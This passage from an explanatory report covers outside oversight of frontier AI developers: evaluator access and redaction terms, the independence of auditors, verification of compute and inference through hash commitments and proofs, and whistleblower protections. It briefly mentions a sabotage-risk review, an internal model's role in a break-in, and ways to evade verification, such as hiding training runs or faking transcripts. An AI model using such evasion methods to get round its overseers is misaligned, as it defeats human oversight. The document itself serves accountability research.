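| Access | Similar to an employee's | A handful of models, selected tests and records. OpenAI decides on requests for more | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and some researchers |
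| Redactions | Anthropic can require them | OpenAI can request cuts to intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI can request cuts to confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Disclosing limits | METR can disclose that redactions occurred and whether its findings depend on the missing material | Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI approved or declined | Apollo can explain how redactions limit its conclusions |

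OpenAI's terms could keep important findings from the public. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. Its public report will therefore leave them out, even though an internal-only model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's best-known failure.

The other term concerns conversations with staff. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that somebody switched off a safeguard for a weekend. Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from logs. The rule prevents Apollo from presenting one person's mistaken memory as fact, but it also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of something true. If OpenAI declines to confirm a claim, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. Apollo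 Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as an essential part of the agreement.

One strength of OpenAI's arrangement is that Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which has the authority to halt a release. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee. Evidence too sensitive to publish can therefore still reach people with the power to act on it, though they will need the time and expertise to understand it.

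After the pilot, Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a more complete assessment with deeper access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's voluntary decision to invite them, but thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that a useful assessment also requires expert evaluators and repeatable tests, not just access, EconoTimes reports.

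### How to read a redacted report

METR's assessment is good evidence that Anthropic's progress has accelerated, but weaker evidence for any exact figure. The published analyses alone are consistent with anything from a slight speed-up to nearly a tripling. Accepting a figure of "about two" therefore means partly trusting METR's judgement of evidence that Anthropic removed.

That trust has some basis. METR had publicly criticised Anthropic's February report, and in November it disagreed with the company about the early warning threshold. Its agreement that the July models posed little catastrophic risk is therefore more informative than agreement from an evaluator that had never found fault with the company, or that needed its permission to publish criticism.

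Because evidence was redacted, a reader can't tell whether another expert would have reached the same view as METR. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. For example, Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. An outside economist who thinks a shortage of computing power will slow research can't check whether METR gave that possibility enough weight.

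Because of the redactions, readers also cannot tell whether the missing evidence strengthens or weakens the case for acceleration. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. METR does describe the missing evidence as its most informative, which fits that reading, but evidence can also be informative because it rules out extreme estimates in either direction.

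A reader also cannot use this assessment to judge the claim about safeguards, because METR investigated how fast Anthropic's models were improving, not whether the company's filters were on in March. METR's access to internal records and staff resembles what an AAL-2 audit would need, but such an audit would examine risks across the whole company.

Evaluators or lawmakers could check evidence that a company redacts from its public reports. An evaluator who sees both versions of a document can judge whether the cuts would mislead readers. METR was able to do this for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) because Anthropic gave it redacted and unredacted drafts. A second auditor could study the evidence behind METR's November estimate and publish only whether it agreed. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress ask to see the full assessment, and supports the journalist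 Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Unlike METR, Congress could then demand further documents without first negotiating a contract with the company.

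## What makes an auditor independent?

The less an auditor would lose by reporting bad news about a company, the more independent it is of that company. METR could examine Anthropic's records only because Anthropic gave it access. Many auditors are in a similar position, because the company they judge chooses them, pays them and decides what they can see. An auditor that upsets the company may not get another contract, so it has a reason to be lenient even if nobody asks it to be.

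### Four kinds of dependence

Suppose the company with the network-attacking model hires an auditor to check its safeguards. The auditor depends on the company financially if it needs the fee, owns shares in the company or hopes to sell it other services. Credit ratings suggest that such dependence can affect assessments. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

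Social dependence comes from friendships, marriages, shared workplaces and hopes of a job. Even an honest auditor who has known the company's head of safety for ten years may find a weak explanation convincing.

An auditor is operationally dependent if it needs the company's offices, computers or software to do its work. For example, an auditor that uses the company's AI model to search the company's records has to trust that model to find everything relevant.

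Finally, an auditor may depend on the company for future access. This can matter even when the company doesn't pay the auditor, because an evaluator known for its inside knowledge of unreleased models would lose much of its standing if companies stopped giving it access.

An auditor chosen by the company it audits can lose money by being honest. Suppose the auditor expects $4 million in future profit from the company, and a harsh report would cut its chance of keeping the contract from 90% to 50%. Honesty would then cost it an expected 0.4 × $4 million = $1.6 million. Suppose also that it would lose a licence worth $10 million if someone exposed a false report. With a 5% chance of exposure, the expected cost of lying is $0.5 million, so an auditor that cared only about money would lie. With a 20% chance, the expected cost is $2 million, and the same auditor would tell the truth. A regulator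 could therefore raise the chance of exposure, or remove the cost of honesty by having someone other than the company choose the auditor.

### The Gujarat experiment

Researchers tried both approaches in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required factories with high pollution potential to hire auditors, who measure emissions three times a year and report to the pollution regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether changing the auditors' incentives would make their reports more honest.

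The existing system had strict rules on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But factories reported paying an average of only 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

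The study covered 473 factories. For two years, about half of them kept the old system, while the researchers and the regulator made four changes for the rest:

- The researchers randomly assigned each factory an auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the readings.
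- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system cut this to about 6%. According to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors under the old system reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when 59% did.

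Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution readings at the factories under the new rules. Replacing dishonest firms with honest ones therefore does not fully explain the improvement.

The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that honest audits changed behaviour mainly where factories faced a serious penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

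The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not measure the effect of each one separately. They argue that the changes support each other. For example, without re-checks, auditors could pocket the higher fee, and if auditors were re-checked but not assigned, factories could still look for a lenient one. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. The study lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that re-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors.

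### What carries over to AI

The most useful finding for AI is that the same audit firms behaved differently under different incentives, so choosing auditors of good character is not enough. Certification and compulsory rotation were not enough either, since Gujarat already had both.

The re-checks are harder to copy for AI. A second engineer can measure the same chimney a week later, but no instrument can measure the chance that a model will help someone attack a hospital. A regulator could re-check narrower claims, such as whether a filter was running on a particular day. But if it paid bonuses only for accuracy on those claims, auditors might neglect larger questions that require judgement.

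Publishing the evidence would let other experts do some of this checking. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so outside scientists can form their own views and notice when a company has chosen an overly friendly evaluator. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, adds that outsiders would still have to trust evaluators not to lie. The approach also depends on what companies allow evaluators to publish, as Anthropic's redactions showed.

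Random assignment needs enough capable auditors. In the first year Gujarat had 42 audit firms for a fairly standard task, whereas few organisations can assess a frontier developer. New auditors would also need time to understand the developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex settings like this.

Gujarat's regulator could also order a utility to cut off a factory's electricity. An honest report about an AI company may have much less effect if nobody who reads it can impose a penalty.

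### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city's rules exclude auditors that helped build or use the tool, have a financial interest in the employer or supplier, or work for either of them during the audit. But employers can still choose and pay the auditor, and they have too much say over whether an audit is necessary.

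In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The 373 employers for which they found no audit didn't necessarily break the law, because some may not have used a tool it covers. The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether it does. An employer that expects an embarrassing audit can decide that its tool plays too small a role to need one, and outsiders usually can't tell whether that is true.

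In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The review called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance checks (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). It made 13 recommendations, and the city agreed to adopt most of them.

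Rules on independence are of little use if companies can avoid the audit. A law for frontier developers would be harder to avoid if it applied to companies above a certain revenue or to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, because a regulator can check both.

### Enron and the Boeing 737 MAX

Selling other services to a client can weaken an auditor's independence. In 2000, the year before the energy company Enron collapsed, its financial auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from auditing it and $27 million from other work for it. Andersen could have lost both sources of income if it had given Enron a harsh audit.

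Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricts the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. It also created a nonprofit board that decides who can audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. But companies still pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US financial regulator also supported compulsory rotation of auditors, which Congress did not adopt.

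Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture raises a similar concern. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture would embed evaluators at Anthropic to attack its newest models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so evaluators who found a flaw serious enough to withdraw a model might disrupt their own employer's business. Anthropic acknowledged in the announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, but said neither existed yet.

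Aviation shows the danger of relying on a company's own employees as inspectors when the regulator knows too little. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX on its behalf. Crashes of the aircraft in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In 2020, investigators for a US House committee found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the agency about software that could push the aircraft's nose down. They also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of responding employees who did certification work for the agency perceived potential "undue pressure".

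Unlike Boeing's inspectors, who worked for Boeing, embedded AI evaluators have the advantage of working for a separate organisation. But the inspectors reported to a regulator that could ground the aircraft, while evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have no comparable public agency to report to.

### The dispute over METR

When Dario Amodei promised in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators in Anthropic, he named METR as an example and compared the role to that of bank supervisors. Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too weak to restrain it.

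Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff. Gyges thinks METR as an organisation would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if the independence rules for financial auditors applied.

METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. Gyges replies that this access is the main product the companies sell and could be worth millions of dollars. Free access probably influences METR less than a fee of equal value, because METR cannot pay salaries with it. But if a company ended free access, METR would have to pay for it or do without, so refusing cash does not entirely remove financial dependence.

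Gyges also traces METR's funding. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which received money from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. More recently, METR received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected this money to reach METR, but concedes that there is no proof. These links show that METR's supporters and Anthropic's belong to overlapping circles, but not that a donor influenced any of METR's findings.

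The remaining objections would apply even if METR had no ties to Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Assigning six people to Anthropic uses about a sixth of METR's staff, and those six can still see only a small part of what the company does. Gyges adds that bank supervisors have government backing, whereas Anthropic can simply ask METR to leave.

In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and had not meant to claim that it provided meaningful oversight. It described its early work with those models as informal pilots.

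Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's team uses Anthropic's offices and equipment, so on a strict reading it does not meet the operational part of this test. The arrangement has a good security reason, since letting evaluators copy secret records to their own computers would make theft easier. Anthropic has given up its veto over the publication of METR's embedded work but can still require redactions.

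METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are evidence against the claim that METR just says what the company wants. They are weaker evidence of how METR would behave if a finding threatened a major release, because neither disagreement did. Gyges is right that METR lacks the power of a bank supervisor, but it can still inform people who have more power, if they believe it.

### Gaps in the evaluators' own rules

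The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has written a standard for independence called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has serious gaps. For example, its question about employment covers whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, so someone who left the developer last month, or hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer no.

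One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic was discussing a job there, yet the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures of the conflict, but the standard did not require the person to withdraw. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

AEF-1 also bars the developer under assessment from controlling the evaluator, but it does not expressly bar the developer's competitors from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds the shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would not rule out its assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A competitor's stake could make an evaluator too harsh, which would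 also mislead the public.

### Which remedies would help?

Each of the main proposals deals with some kinds of dependence and leaves others.

| Remedy | What it could improve | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment by a third party | The company could no longer shop for a lenient auditor | There may be too few capable auditors, and the company could still obstruct the one it gets |
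| Pooled funding | An auditor's income would not depend on pleasing one company | Friendships, job offers and the need for access |
| Accreditation | Readers would know that an auditor met minimum standards of skill and impartiality | An accredited auditor could still want to please its client |
| Cooling-off periods | Auditors could not move straight to or from a company they assess | The rules would exclude some of the few people with relevant experience |
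| An auditor of auditors | Poor or dishonest work would carry a risk of exposure | The second body would need access to the same secrets, and could have conflicts of its own |
| Government evaluators | They would not need the company's business, and a law could guarantee their access | Shortages of staff, political pressure and job offers from industry |

Pooled funding would change little for an evaluator such as METR that already refuses fees. METR would benefit more from a legal right of access that Anthropic could not withdraw. For Accenture, pooled funding would remove the conflict of interest created by the evaluation fee, but not the one created by using Claude Code throughout its business.

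If companies contribute voluntarily to a fund for audits, the largest contributor can threaten to leave. A compulsory levy would prevent this, provided the companies did not control how the fund spent it. A simpler reform is to make companies pay for an audit before they know the result. Credit rating agencies agreed to charge upfront under a 2008 settlement with New York's attorney general, although an agency that wants repeat business still has a reason to give generous ratings.

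Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues for accreditation, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of assessors' work. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would profit if companies had to buy it. The argument still has merit, because someone skilled at testing AI models may know little about auditing a company's procedures, or vice versa. Gujarat's experience suggests that accreditation needs to be backed by re-checks.

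The White House Accord does not provide for any of the six. Under its December timetable, each company hires its own external auditor. Desai points out that the Accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore keep the promise by hiring a close business partner.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. But this requirement does not by itself create a fund, a cooling-off period or a body to assign auditors. Unless the state defines "independent" strictly and checks the auditors' work, a developer could comply by using an auditor that it chose, paid and hoped to hire again.

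## What can be verified without trusting the company's word?

Outside auditors usually work with a company's consent and see the records it gives them. Technical evidence and accounts from employees who saw what the company did depend less on its honesty. Technical evidence includes electricity readings from a data centre or a mathematical proof attached to a chatbot's answer.

Suppose the company with the network-attacking model promises a regulator that it will keep its next training run below an agreed size and give customers the exact version of the model that outside evaluators tested. To check the first promise, the regulator has to find out what thousands of chips did over several months. To check the second, it has to confirm that the answers customers receive come from the same weights the evaluators tested.

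Much of the research on such checks concerns treaties, since rival states have even less reason to take each other's word. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says a verifier must confirm both that the declared uses of AI chips are what their owner says they are and that there are no undeclared uses. It describes six largely independent ways to do this. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence gathering.

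### Measuring how much computing a company used

The size of a training run depends on the number of chips, their speed, how much of that speed they achieve, and how long they run. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the company trains on 100,000 of them for 29 days (2.5 million seconds) and they average 40% of their top speed, the run uses:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.5 million ≈ 10²⁶ operations

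California's SB 53 sets its threshold by the amount of computation used to train a model. An inspector can count the chips, but normally has to ask the company how busy they were. A power meter provides a rough check, because a busy chip draws more electricity than an idle one. The pattern of power use may also help distinguish training a model from answering customers' questions. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, describes such readings as noisy and coarse. The coarseness can be an advantage, because it reveals fewer trade secrets.

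Other devices would record more. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that captures the traffic of a group of chips, so that a verifier can later compare it with what the owner declared. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a design in which a separate processor inside a tamper-proof case would count a chip's operations. This design could even support claims about what the chips did not do, such as a certain kind of training.

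Some chips can already sign a statement of which software they are running. But anyone who relies on the statement has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and according to the workshop report, the feature offers limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip. The feature is also generally unsuitable for the largest models.

Even a perfect count of operations would not show whether the model was dangerous. Baker and colleagues argue more generally that a verifier can confirm that a company stayed below a technical limit without knowing whether the limit was set at the right level.

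### Checking a training run against a committed record

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to find out what a company had trained as well as how much computing it had used. The method relies on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and nobody can feasibly find a different file that produces the same string. A company that hands over a hash today has therefore committed itself to the file without revealing it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, sets out roughly these steps:

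1. At random moments, each chip copies the part of the model in its memory and records a hash of the copy. If the moments were predictable, the company could swap in harmless data just beforehand.
2. The company keeps a transcript of the training run, containing the data in order, the settings, and copies of the whole model at regular intervals. It gives the verifier hashes of all this.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, read the recorded hashes and look for signs of tampering.
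4. The company loads the matching transcript onto a small group of computers that both sides trust and that have no outside connection.
5. These computers repeat a few short stretches of the training and compare the results with the saved copies. They can then check whether the run followed the rules, for example by testing the finished model.

The comparison in the last step has to allow for small differences, because the same training run on the same chips never comes out exactly alike. If the saved model is *W* and the repeated one is *W′*, the verifier accepts the record when the distance between them is below a small tolerance *ε*:

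‖*W* − *W′*‖ < *ε*

Large training runs are easier to catch because they leave traces on more chips. Shavit considered an owner with 100,000 chips, each saving a copy about every ten days. He calculated that, for a 90% chance of catching an illegal run, inspectors would have to examine 60 chips a year if the run used about 10²⁶ operations, and 24,300 if it was the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

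The proposal's fifth step has a serious gap because a cheating company might construct a false transcript that passes the comparison. Researchers had already defeated earlier versions of the method this way, and Shavit left a provably secure version as an open problem. Many older chips also lack the necessary security features. Once a company has trained a forbidden model, it can copy the weights undetectably and run them on ordinary hardware.

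A cryptographic proof of the whole training run would remove the need to rely on repeating a few stretches of it. But the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls training substantially harder to prove than a single answer from a model, because training takes a long time, often involves randomness, and is orders of magnitude more complex.

### What random checks miss

Suppose the company hands over 10,000 training records and 1% of them are false. As in the audit of computing jobs, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, provided that checking a false record always exposes it. The number of checks needed depends mainly on how common false records are. If only 0.1% of a very large set were false, the verifier would need about 3,000 checks for the same chance.

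All this assumes that the company hands over the false records. If it leaves out the 100 incriminating records and provides only the other 9,900, the verifier has no chance of finding one, even by checking every record provided.

A verifier needs a total from another source to notice that records are missing. If the company owns 10,000 chips, they provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its records account for only 6.5 million, the remaining 700,000 need an explanation. The chips may have been idle or broken, or they may have been training a model. At 40% of top speed, 700,000 chip-hours amount to about 10²⁴ operations, more than three times as many as it took to train GPT-3.

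Power readings could show whether the chips were busy during the missing hours. But if the readings are accurate only to within 5%, the company could hide up to 360,000 chip-hours in the margin of error.

A second data centre that the verifier doesn't know about would defeat this method too, since its chips would be in neither total. Shavit proposed an international directory that would record each chip's owner from the factory onward. This might be feasible because in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips that were advanced enough. Baker and colleagues would also rely on intelligence agencies and on employees who know about the second site.

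### Proving which model wrote an answer

The second promise, that customers get the model that evaluators tested, is easier to check. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, an open-source prototype that the company released in November with collaborators at several universities and companies. Inference means running a finished model to produce an answer, and FlashProve proves that a particular answer came from a committed set of weights.

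The provider first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights, similar to a hash. It then converts the model into a version that uses only whole numbers. Ordinary AI chips round decimals, and the result can depend on the order in which the chips add the numbers, so an honest provider may run the same computation twice and get different answers.

For each proof, the provider expresses the calculation as a very large set of equations connecting the weights, the prompt and the answer. Checking every equation would take as long as running the model, so the provider combines them into polynomials, which the checker can test at random points. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 points. If the checker picks one of 2⁶⁴ possible points, the chance that a false calculation passes is at most:

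1,000 ÷ 2⁶⁴ ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁷

Real systems combine many tests of this kind. The provider also uses random numbers to mask the values the checker sees, so the checker learns that the equations hold but nothing about the weights. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with about 400 billion parameters. The only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). FlashProve produces proofs at about 110 tokens per second on a single H100 GPU. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a customer can check a proof in about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

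Proving an answer still takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model. At 72 times, a provider that spends $100 million a year on chips to answer questions would spend another $7.2 billion to prove every answer, or $7.2 million to prove one in 1,000. The smaller sample could be enough to catch a provider that often substitutes a cheaper model, as long as the provider learns which answers it must prove only after giving them.

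FlashProve does not yet prove everything a customer might want to know. According to Solberg (2026) in *Sable*, a proof covers only one token by default, and an optional setting covers a whole reply but applies a looser test. If the provider cuts a reply short, FlashProve accepts it as a shorter reply. The whole-number model also differs slightly from the original. In tests on two sets of text, its top-ranked next token differed from the original's 6.8% and 9.4% of the time.

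Solberg works for a company that built a rival system, Sable, which proves a whole reply, including where it stops. Proving 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model costs about 6.4 cents. But Sable doesn't completely hide the weights. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak them, so Sable suits open models better than secret ones.

Anthropic wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Pogorelec notes that a weakness remains because the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match.

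A proof of inference can show that a test result applies to the model in use. If evaluators tested a model with one fingerprint and customers receive proofs for another, the evaluators' findings may no longer apply. Such a proof cannot show that a model is safe, or that the company isn't running a more dangerous one elsewhere.

A verifier can use fewer resources by repeating the calculation. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) detects unauthorised changes to a model by taking a compact fingerprint of its intermediate calculations. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce the rounding differences between chips, which makes exact comparison possible. But the verifier needs the weights to repeat the calculation, so a company with a secret model would have to let the verifier run it on secure machines.

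### What is ready to use

The table compares the main methods. It includes whistleblower programmes, which Baker and colleagues consider ready to implement.

| Method | State in late 2026 | Main cost | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power readings | Meters exist, but identifying the type of work is at an early stage | Installing and securing sensors | What the model learned |
| Network taps | Mostly designs | New devices that both sides trust | Activity at hidden sites |
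| Repeating sampled work | Prototypes | Trusted computers and access to the weights | Work that nobody recorded |
| Proof of inference | Working prototypes | For FlashProve, 70 to 95 times the normal chip time | Whether the model is safe, or what else is running |
| Proof of a whole training run | Small-scale research | Far more than for inference | Whether other runs took place |
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready | Protecting the people who report | Anything that no willing employee knows |

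Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), who disclaims expertise, thinks that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work.

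Researchers also disagree about which tools to build first. A simple rule would ban all training and allow monitored chips to run only approved models. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) warns against putting most technical and political effort into checking such a rule. Verifying training is harder, but it would let some training continue under agreed limits.

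### How corporate fraud comes to light

Research on fraud suggests that employees notice things official inspectors miss. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10%, and the main financial regulator 7%.

Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, compared with 14% in industries without such rewards. Of the employees the researchers could identify, 82% said that after exposing fraud they were fired, quit under pressure or lost responsibilities.

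The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found a similar pattern in the 1,921 cases covered by *Occupational Fraud 2024*. Tips uncovered 43% of the cases, and external audits uncovered 3%. About half of the tips came from employees. Many of the cases involved staff stealing from their employer, which management wants to know about. Managers at an AI company may be much less eager to learn that their own launch was reckless. Neither study could count undiscovered frauds.

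Someone is also more likely to report a violation if more people know about it. If 20 employees know, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If only five know, it is about 23%. Fear of dismissal would affect all of them at once, so the true chances could be much lower.

### Who may report, and to whom

A whistleblower protection law forbids employers from punishing people for making certain reports to certain recipients. The table compares California's SB 53, the EU's rules and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that US senators from both parties introduced in May 2025.

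| | SB 53 | EU rules | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants, among others | Employees and contractors |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act | A breach of federal law, a security weakness that could let someone steal AI technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
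| Who may receive the report | The state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | The company or a public authority, and in some cases the public | Managers, regulators, law enforcement or Congress |

SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. The company must give monthly updates to the person who reported a concern and quarterly updates to its officers and directors. The quarterly updates give directors information that management might otherwise keep from them.

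The EU protects whistleblowers through a 2019 directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Staff can go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. The AI Office has had an anonymous online reporting channel since November 2025. But an engineer employed in San Francisco may find it hard to enforce European employment protections against a Californian company.

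### Dangerous but legal conduct

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. Suppose the company cuts its testing of the network-attacking model from four weeks to one, and an engineer thinks the release could shut down hospitals. The company's safety framework sets no minimum testing period, so the company has broken no rule.

SB 53 partly covers this case, because the engineer may report a danger without alleging a breach. But it covers only employees responsible for safety risks. A salesperson who read the same email would not be covered, although California's general whistleblower law would protect them for reporting a suspected violation. The danger must also be catastrophic, which SB 53 defines as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that encouraged 60 people to harm themselves in 60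 separate conversations would probably not qualify.

The EU's rules have a different gap. If the AI Act does not apply to models that stay inside a company, a warning about such a model may not concern a breach. The directive still protects people who had reasonable grounds to think their report fell within its scope. The proposed federal act would go furthest, because it would cover a company's failure to respond to a substantial danger even if the company broke no law. Of the three, only the EU's rules protect disclosure to the public.

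### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees of AI companies can also lose money by speaking out. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, estimated that his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

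Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that the clause should not have existed. The company released former staff from the promise. The threat may still have kept people silent for years, because they could not know that OpenAI would never carry it out.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were insufficient because many AI risks were not yet regulated. SB 53 now bars contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, but it does not give them a right to speak to journalists.

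### The resignations of 2026

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged afterward. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, but judged the company's current models low-risk. Coxon and Hubinger, who stayed, both took the danger seriously, and seem to have disagreed more about whether working at Anthropic was a responsible way to deal with it than about the danger itself.

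David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). The company had slowed its training in August but restarted its largest run ten days later.

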